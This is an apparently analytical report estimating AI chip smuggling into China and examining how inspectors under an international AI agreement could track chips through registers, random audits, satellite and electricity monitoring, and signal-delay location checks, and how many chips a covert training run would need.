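ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought about 452,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is the CNAS figure for 2024 plus ChinaTalk's own figure for 2025. Epoch AI has set the medians side by side:

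| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI thinks that smugglers favoured newer models. It assumes that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS model, where the rest were older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100-equivalent. If it had used Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure, its total would be about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

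The medians are close, and each lies well inside the others' ranges, but this agreement is less reassuring because the three groups shared evidence. ChinaTalk used CNAS's result for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's vendor numbers and most of its assumptions about sales. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria all gave Epoch AI feedback on its report. The main independent contribution is Epoch AI's list of diversions, but five of its twelve entries also appear in Epoch AI's evidence on dealers.

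Estimates from such models can change a lot. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median forecast was that 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Twenty months later, their median estimate for 2024 was eleven times higher.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs statistics offer evidence that does not depend on prosecutors or dealers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI compared the two countries' records. She found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

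If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers at the Supermicro price, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if importers declared those prices, the quantity would be 90,000 to 120,000. Both estimates are well below the 660,000 and consistent with it, since Malaysia is only one of several routes.

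Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, which gives an exporter without one a strong reason to lie to customs there. An importer who breaks no Chinese law has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. Malaysian officials have caught some of these false declarations. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) (the figure is in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October. Together, the two shipments were worth less than 1 percent of the gap.

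Such a gap can also have innocent causes. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where the ship or aircraft is going. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through Singapore can therefore appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not be recorded as exports. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently or value it at different points in its journey.

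A server also does not necessarily contain a restricted chip. Chinese companies legally bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025, and some of these may have arrived in servers from Malaysia. Trade categories such as "computer systems" are also broad. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in that category reached $1.87 billion in a single month, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, so such a rise is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

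The gap is therefore good evidence that a large smuggling route through Malaysia could exist, but it is only weak evidence of the route's size. Comparing the same figures for ordinary goods, such as desktop computers, would show how large a gap to expect without smuggling.

Records of individual shipments reveal far less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used trade and corporate data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger.

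### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has long maintained that smuggling is negligible. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. The company has also said that illicit trade would burden its business and that it insists that its partners comply with export rules.

American court cases contradict the claim that there is no evidence. Sun has pleaded guilty, and a plea deal in the Hao Global case, also on Epoch AI's list, indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Nvidia would not necessarily know about such shipments. According to Patel, it has repeatedly said that it cannot see what happens to its hardware after it leaves authorised channels. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties under American law only for wilful violations, which gives chip companies little reason to look.

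Smuggling that makes up a small part of a company's sales could still exceed what an agreement can tolerate. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is less than 6 percent of the computing power that Nvidia had sold by late 2025, and even 1.6 million would be about 14 percent. But if an agreement could tolerate only 200,000 missing H100-equivalents in one country, the median would be more than three times the limit, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range would exceed it.

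Nvidia is more convincing when it argues that smuggled chips are hard to use. It does not service them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can keep a large cluster running without its help. Many smuggled chips have also gone to small buyers. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Both problems would slow anyone assembling a large cluster from smuggled chips, but they would matter less to a government that could pay for its own repair staff and order owners to hand over their chips.

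### Where smuggled chips fit in the world count

Epoch AI's world total already includes the smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia originally sold all of them. Adding 660,000 to the 20 million would count them twice.

The smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI assigns to unnamed owners outside China, which are part of the 4.5 million without a named company. Epoch AI attributes only about 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners, and ChinaTalk's figures for China's legal imports (460,000) and chips made by Huawei (700,000) add up to slightly more than that without counting any smuggled ones. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up a fifth of the 3.36 million, and at the top of the range almost half. Some could instead be among the chips credited to named companies, if Nvidia was mistaken about its customers.

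Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that further tracing might reduce the 4.5 million to about a million. At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips alone would account for two-thirds of that million, and at the top of its range they would exceed it. An analyst might still reach a million by matching smuggled chips to front companies on paper, but the chips would be in another country.

A complete declaration from China would also have to include more chips than the ownership data show. If the median estimate is right, the country had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An inspector who relied on the ownership data would expect 1.12 million, and would accept a declaration that left out every smuggled chip.

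Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are a separate category, which ChinaTalk estimates amounted to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. American rules generally allow such rentals if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company is headquartered in China. The largest uncertain item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Oracle is one of the companies whose chips Epoch AI has already traced.

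The host country would declare rented chips, so nobody would have to search for them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. That seems too reassuring, since the chips in a training run need fast connections with one another, but a slow connection to the customer does little harm.

Megaspeed shows why analysts need to distinguish smuggled chips from chips rented abroad. It rented out chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Alibaba and others, which is generally legal. The suspicion of smuggling concerns only the chips that Nvidia could not at first find. In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures put the share at about 52 percent, but less than a third of that is smuggled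 and the rest is rented abroad.

### From export controls to an agreement

These estimates describe smuggling under American export controls, which China does not recognise and has no duty to enforce. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security spent $55 million enforcing the controls in 2024. According to Grunewald and Fist, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The bureau had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-Chinese agreement limit what these officers can investigate inside China.

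Inspectors under an agreement would have more access and information, because China would have accepted their presence, they could test a register with random checks, and they would know the serial number of every new chip. If monitoring at the factories worked, dealers could no longer get a steady supply of unregistered chips. The scale of smuggling in 2025 is therefore a poor forecast of how many new chips would go missing after an agreement took effect, though it is a better guide to how many chips would already be in unexpected places on the first day.

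Many of those would be fairly easy to find, because their owners use them openly. The buyer in the case of the 2,400 H100s was an electrical appliance company. Grunewald reports that, according to Chinese financing filings, the leading Chinese developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the Chinese government ordered every owner to register, most ordinary businesses would have little reason to refuse. Some might fear exposing their suppliers to American prosecutors, so an agreement might have to promise that nobody would use the register to prosecute suppliers.

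A government that wanted to hide chips would leave much less evidence than smugglers do. Dealers advertise because they need customers, and half of Epoch AI's estimate depends on those advertisements. American prosecutors can bring charges because someone under their jurisdiction broke an export law. A state that hid lawfully acquired chips would need no dealers and break no export law, so the 25 percent detection rate, already a guess for smuggling, does not apply to it.

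Even for smuggling, the rate includes schemes that investigators discover years later. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and they announced charges almost two and a half years later, in March 2026. Prosecutors can still win a conviction after such a delay, but a secret training run could start and finish in that time.

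## Physical searches, audits and location checks

Roughly 17 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are in data centres that Epoch AI has not located. Inspectors with satellite images, electricity records and a right to enter buildings could greatly reduce this number, but would have much more trouble finding small or deliberately concealed sites.

### Facilities of four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites with 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents to find the size at which a data centre stops looking different from other buildings. The most useful external sign is cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

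A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore easy to notice from above.

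Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | If nobody conceals the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellite images and power records both reveal it |
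| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellite images reveal it, and power records narrow the search |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Satellite images fail, but aerial photographs and power records may help |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Physical methods fail, but sales records and informants may help |

The power figures are approximate. Scher and Thiergart, for example, put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Aerial photographs show more detail than satellite images, but the aircraft need access to the country's airspace. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for a wide search.

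Concealment weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect inspectors to struggle with well-hidden sites that have strong security.

### One classifier and four misses

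The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes largely from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier for recognising data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many larger facilities the sample contained, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If there were 20, the classifier could still miss up to 14 percent of such facilities, at 95 percent confidence. With 100, that upper limit would fall to 3 percent.

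Four facilities are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest facility missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the true boundary could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single study can show detection is possible at some size but cannot establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

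A search also depends on the rate of false alarms, which they do not report. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*), so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would send inspectors to about 59,000 buildings unnecessarily. Parshall also says that satellites readily detect facilities above 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for that figure, so it is not independent confirmation.

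Even if 10 MW is the right boundary, a site of that size can hold more computing power every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. By Parshall's figures, some of Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled servers already use about half as much power per H100-equivalent as an H100 server, so a 10 MW site filled with them would hold roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents rather than 10,000.

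### Electricity records

Koopmanschap and Barten think power records are no use for finding a site with 100 H100-equivalents, because millions of American businesses use similar amounts of electricity. Parshall is more optimistic, even about a site with only 16 H100s, because the timing of its electricity use is unusual. Such a site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households.

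Parshall compares each building's average power use with its peak. The ratio is about 0.5 for a typical business, which uses much less power at night, and close to 1 for chips that train continuously. In a set of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly ratio above 0.9. If the same share applied to all roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. The measured buildings were not a representative sample, and a national model that Parshall also uses puts the number below ten. Either number would be manageable, given that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

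Utilities have tracked down hidden electricity use before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 H100s by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from different levels of its network to find where power was disappearing, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Parshall's conclusion applies to a country searching its own territory with meter readings it trusts. A government could use the method to catch a private company that was cheating. But if foreign inspectors suspected the government itself, they would have to rely on data from utilities under that government's influence.

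For sites hidden well enough to defeat the meter analysis, Parshall proposes random visits. He estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could conceal a 16-chip site. If a secret project used 131 of them, about 2,650 visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years. Under a broader definition of possible hiding places, the number of visits needed rises to about 6,750 a year. Both figures hold only if an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips. If inspectors succeeded only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

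Splitting a fleet of chips among many small sites makes each one harder to find, but it also gives inspectors more chances to find at least one. Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, independently of the others. With 20 sites, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 64 percent, and with 200 it is almost certain. More sites also mean more electricians and technicians who might reveal the project. One discovery would prove that the project existed, but inspectors would still have to find the other sites.

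### From buildings to chips

A satellite image of a data centre does not show how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates one site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. It bases this on satellite images, regulatory filings, a model that estimates power from cooling equipment, and assumptions about which chips Google had available.

Capacity estimates based on cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two, according to TechSpot. At a site as large as the one in Omaha, that would be an error of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. Some other evidence is quite informal. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note on why 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were thought to be running at one site. The reasons given were that the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had tweeted about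 the site.

Inspectors who can enter a building can count the chips, so they do not need such inferences. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also compare the building with its design, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms.

### Random checks of a register

Inspectors can test whether a register is correct by checking a sample of chips. Proposals for sampling AI chips go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this scheme, every chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training. Inspectors draw chips at random from a directory of owners and examine each one where it is installed or at a neutral site. They confirm its serial number, read the saved records and look for signs of tampering. Finding one chip from a forbidden training run is enough to expose the run.

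Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP completed in 30 days would occupy at least 1,300 of them, or about one in 7,800. To have a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine roughly 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

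Testing only whether listed chips are where they should be takes far fewer checks. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on the register is absent. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* chips drawn independently are all present with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one absence is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *f*. With 20 million chips on the register, this gives:

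| Absent chips | Share of the register | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 |

At Shavit's rate, six inspectors could do 5,990 checks a year, although checking chips chosen at random worldwide would require a lot of travel. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing. If the register grew to 45 million chips, finding one of 10,000 missing chips would take about 13,500 checks.

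### What spoils the calculation

Some chips will be absent for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a clerical error. If 1 percent of listed chips were absent for these reasons, 5,990 checks would find about 60 of them missing. If a government had secretly removed another 10,000 chips, the same checks would find about three more. Inspectors would have to investigate all 63 cases, because the total alone would not look suspicious. They would need more than 400,000 checks to distinguish an absence rate of 1.05 percent from 1 percent by counting alone.

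The formula also assumes that each check is an independent draw from the whole register, but inspectors will be tempted to save travel by checking many chips in each building they visit. For example, a register might list 10,000 chips in each of 2,000 halls, with 200,000 of the 20 million chips absent. If the absences are spread evenly, about 100 checks in each of three halls have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if 20 halls are empty and the rest are full, a visit to three halls has only a 3 percent chance of including an empty one. Inspectors would need to visit about 280 halls for a 95 percent chance.

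Shavit describes a related problem in which a government makes several firms each contribute a small part of their chips to a forbidden training run, so that an audit of any one firm is less likely to catch it. Shavit proposes sampling chips from all owners as if one owner held them all, which requires many more checks.

Inspectors must also recognise substitutes, such as the replicas alleged in the Supermicro case. If they spot a substitute only half the time, they need 598 checks instead of the 299, and if they never spot one, no number of checks is enough. Serial numbers are often burned into the chip, so inspectors can read them electronically instead of trusting a label.

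The inspected party must not be able to influence which chips the inspectors see. If a government can close 5 percent of its halls to inspectors, and all the absent chips are listed in those halls, checks elsewhere will find nothing. Advance notice is a similar problem because it gives the government time to prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this criticism of an American bill that provides for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice.

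Even perfect sampling from the register cannot find a chip that was never listed, so the fraction *f* counts only registered chips that are missing. Inspectors can partly make up for this by picking machines in the hall and looking them up on the register. This reveals unlisted chips, but only in buildings the inspectors already know about, which may be why Nvidia's first count at Megaspeed fell short.

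### Location by signal delay

A chip that can prove its location over the internet would save inspectors many visits. Scher and Thiergart's method times the chip's signed replies to a server at a known place and uses the delay to calculate the farthest the chip could be from that server.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, could answer a Singapore server within a millisecond or two. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds by fibre.

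A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a distant chip can't be made to seem close unless someone has extracted its key. Faking a location is therefore hard, though an honest owner may fail to prove a true one. Accuracy depends on how close the server is and how direct the connection is. Each extra millisecond of delay adds about 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so a delay of two milliseconds leaves a radius of about 200 kilometres by fibre. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

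Locating chips by signal delay suits export controls better than an agreement between states. A customs official mainly wants to know which country a chip is in. Inspectors under an agreement need to know that it is in the hall where they installed their cameras, and signal delay cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city. If the main suspect is a government hiding chips on its own territory, knowing the country is of little help.

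A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond to a location check. Most chips that fail to respond would probably be broken or idle, but inspectors would have a list of their serial numbers and could ask about those chips and focus visits on them.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers software that can report roughly where its chips are. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Nvidia originally described the software as "opt-in". In May 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence generally available at no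 cost, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

Neoclouds outside the United States must now use location checks, which were previously optional, to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). These requirements cover the type of customer involved in the Megaspeed affair. But the results go to Nvidia, whereas an agreement would need inspectors who could see the data themselves.

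American law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" to reveal illegal diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, on-site audits and other methods, so it might not lead to location checks by signal delay. In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill, with the final text expected in December.

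The industry disagrees about whether such tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds suggests that reporting a chip's country, at least, is feasible, but it does not show that the system would withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

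### New chips and old ones

Location checks work best for chips that have not yet left the factory. The maker can build in the security features, record the private key and register the chip before anyone can hide it. If the chip later stops responding, inspectors know its serial number and last confirmed location.

Many older chips lack the hardware needed for location checks. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might be impossible to upgrade, or even for governments to locate, and that these chips would limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect. An agreement could register existing chips in stages, but each stage would depend on owners declaring what they have. Software can add some location reporting to chips already in use, but the operator has to install it, and someone hiding a chip has a strong reason not to.

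The American bill would mostly affect new chips too. It covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect. An older chip would come under it if its owner moved it lawfully, but a smuggler would ignore the requirement. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. If Congress passed it in December 2026 and the department took the full year, exporters could ship chips without the mechanism until late 2027. With sales growing 2.5 times a year, the world stock would by then be over 100 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what it was at the end of 2025.

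## How many chips a covert training run needs

A covert training run exceeds an agreed limit and uses chips that inspectors do not watch. The number of chips needed depends mainly on the size of the run. About 117 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, one of the stricter proposed limits, in 100 days. Matching the largest run reported for 2026 in the same time would take roughly 105,000 chips.

### From operations to chips

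The number of chips needed is the size of the run divided by the work that one chip can do in the time available:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 50 percent utilisation, it performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ a second, or 8.55 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 11,700 chip-days, which could mean 1,000 chips for 11.7 days or 100 chips for 117 days.

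Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the same calculation for a table in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic".

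| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²² FLOP | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 116.9 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 730.7 |
| 1 | 116.9 | 11,691 |

The formula also reproduces Shavit's figure of 1,300 chips for a 30-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips three times as fast as an H100.

Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering existing clusters closely matches these times. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Each deadline falls shortly before the smallest clusters it covers could finish a banned run. But a much larger cluster with the same deadline could finish before monitoring starts. One with 9,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours, yet go unmonitored until day 10.

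### The largest runs of 2026

AI companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that almost none exist for the leading models of the past year. If an estimate of 100,000 chips were wrong by that much, the true number could be as low as 3,300 or as high as 3 million.

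The best public figure for the training compute of a leading 2026 model comes from the New York Times, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations to train, about fifty million times the 18 quintillion that GPT-1 took in 2018. Multiplying those last two numbers gives 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4, almost three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

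Anthropic's runs seem to have been much smaller. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases far less. These models included some that advanced the frontier. Grok 3 became the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI had projected that about 30 models would do so by the start of 2027.

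However, McCandlish wrote "most", and the exceptions could be the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's top models. Nesov supposes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would take about 35,000 H100s running for 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or 70,000 with the 16-bit arithmetic that Nesov has in mind.

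The next table applies the formula to a 100-day run. It includes two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, whose sizes Scher and colleagues give.

| Total FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Runs near this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 117 | DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 1,170 | gpt-oss-120B took about half of this |
| 10²⁶ | 11,700 | Most Claude models of 2026 took less |
| 10²⁷ | 117,000 | Grok 4 took half of this, GPT-6 Astra about 90 percent |
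| 10²⁸ | 1.17 million | None known |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, had access to about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 11,700 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have been about 1 percent of them.

Outsiders can also estimate a run's computation from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion such active parameters and trained on about 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 450 billion by 27 trillion gives 7.3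 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits McCandlish's statement. Nesov had lowered an earlier guess to fit that statement, so the match isn't independent support.

### Utilisation, number format and time

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the number of chips can move. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Assumptions | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50 percent utilisation, 100 days | 11,700 |
| 30 percent utilisation | 19,500 |
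| 16-bit arithmetic | 23,400 |
| 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilisation | 39,000 |
| A year instead of 100 days | 3,200 |
| A year, with 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilisation | 10,700 |

The same ratios hold for runs of other sizes.

The first line probably underestimates how many chips a covert project would need. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more, whereas the formula gives 117,000 for 100 days. With 16-bit arithmetic, the formula gives 234,000. With 8-bit arithmetic, it gives 200,000 only if utilisation falls to 29 percent. To be safe, inspectors should still plan around 117,000, since a well-run project might manage with that many.

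Developers have usually trained in 16-bit arithmetic because it is more precise than 8-bit. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while Nvidia's newer Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. Chips are usually converted to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, which overstates how fast Rubin chips are at 16-bit work. A 16-bit run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take 23,400 H100s, or Rubin chips rated at about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

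A treaty must also say how to count 8-bit operations. If each one counted as half an operation, a project could double the size of its run without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as more than one.

A developer can spread a training run over many small sites, but the run becomes less efficient. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this tradeoff with a simulation.

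The length of the run matters more than the other two assumptions because the project can choose it freely. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts a year needs about 3,200 H100s, which draw roughly 3.2 megawatts. Clymer's satellite classifier missed a site that draws at least that much. Over 100 days, the same run would draw almost 12 megawatts, which the classifier would probably have detected. Frontier developers have also been lengthening their runs, and Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

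If algorithms keep improving, however, a very long run achieves less than a shorter one that starts later and ends at the same time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical average by which the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If a project with a fixed number of chips and a fixed deadline waits *s* years before starting, it loses *s* years of computing, but each operation is worth 3ˢ times as much as at the outset. The project gets the most from its chips by training for the last 1 ÷ ln 3 years before the deadline, or about 11 months.

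If an agreement succeeded in stopping research on algorithms, a covert project would gain nothing by waiting for better ones, so it could reasonably train for several years. Over three years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 1,070 H100s. More chips would break down in that time, and inspectors and informants would have longer to find the site, but it would draw only about a megawatt.

### What the final run leaves out

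All these numbers are for one successful run. A developer also needs chips beforehand to test designs and data on smaller models, and afterwards to use the finished model.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now use much more compute for later stages and for generating artificial training data with other models. Counts of a run's size often leave out both.

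McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification reported by backslashN. A covert run of that type would therefore not need a separate allowance for reinforcement learning, but experiments and artificial data would still add to the total.

Experiments probably make the largest difference to the number of chips needed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it divided its computing power that year about evenly between research and serving customers. Half of those chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 12 days, or do about 30 times as much work in a year.

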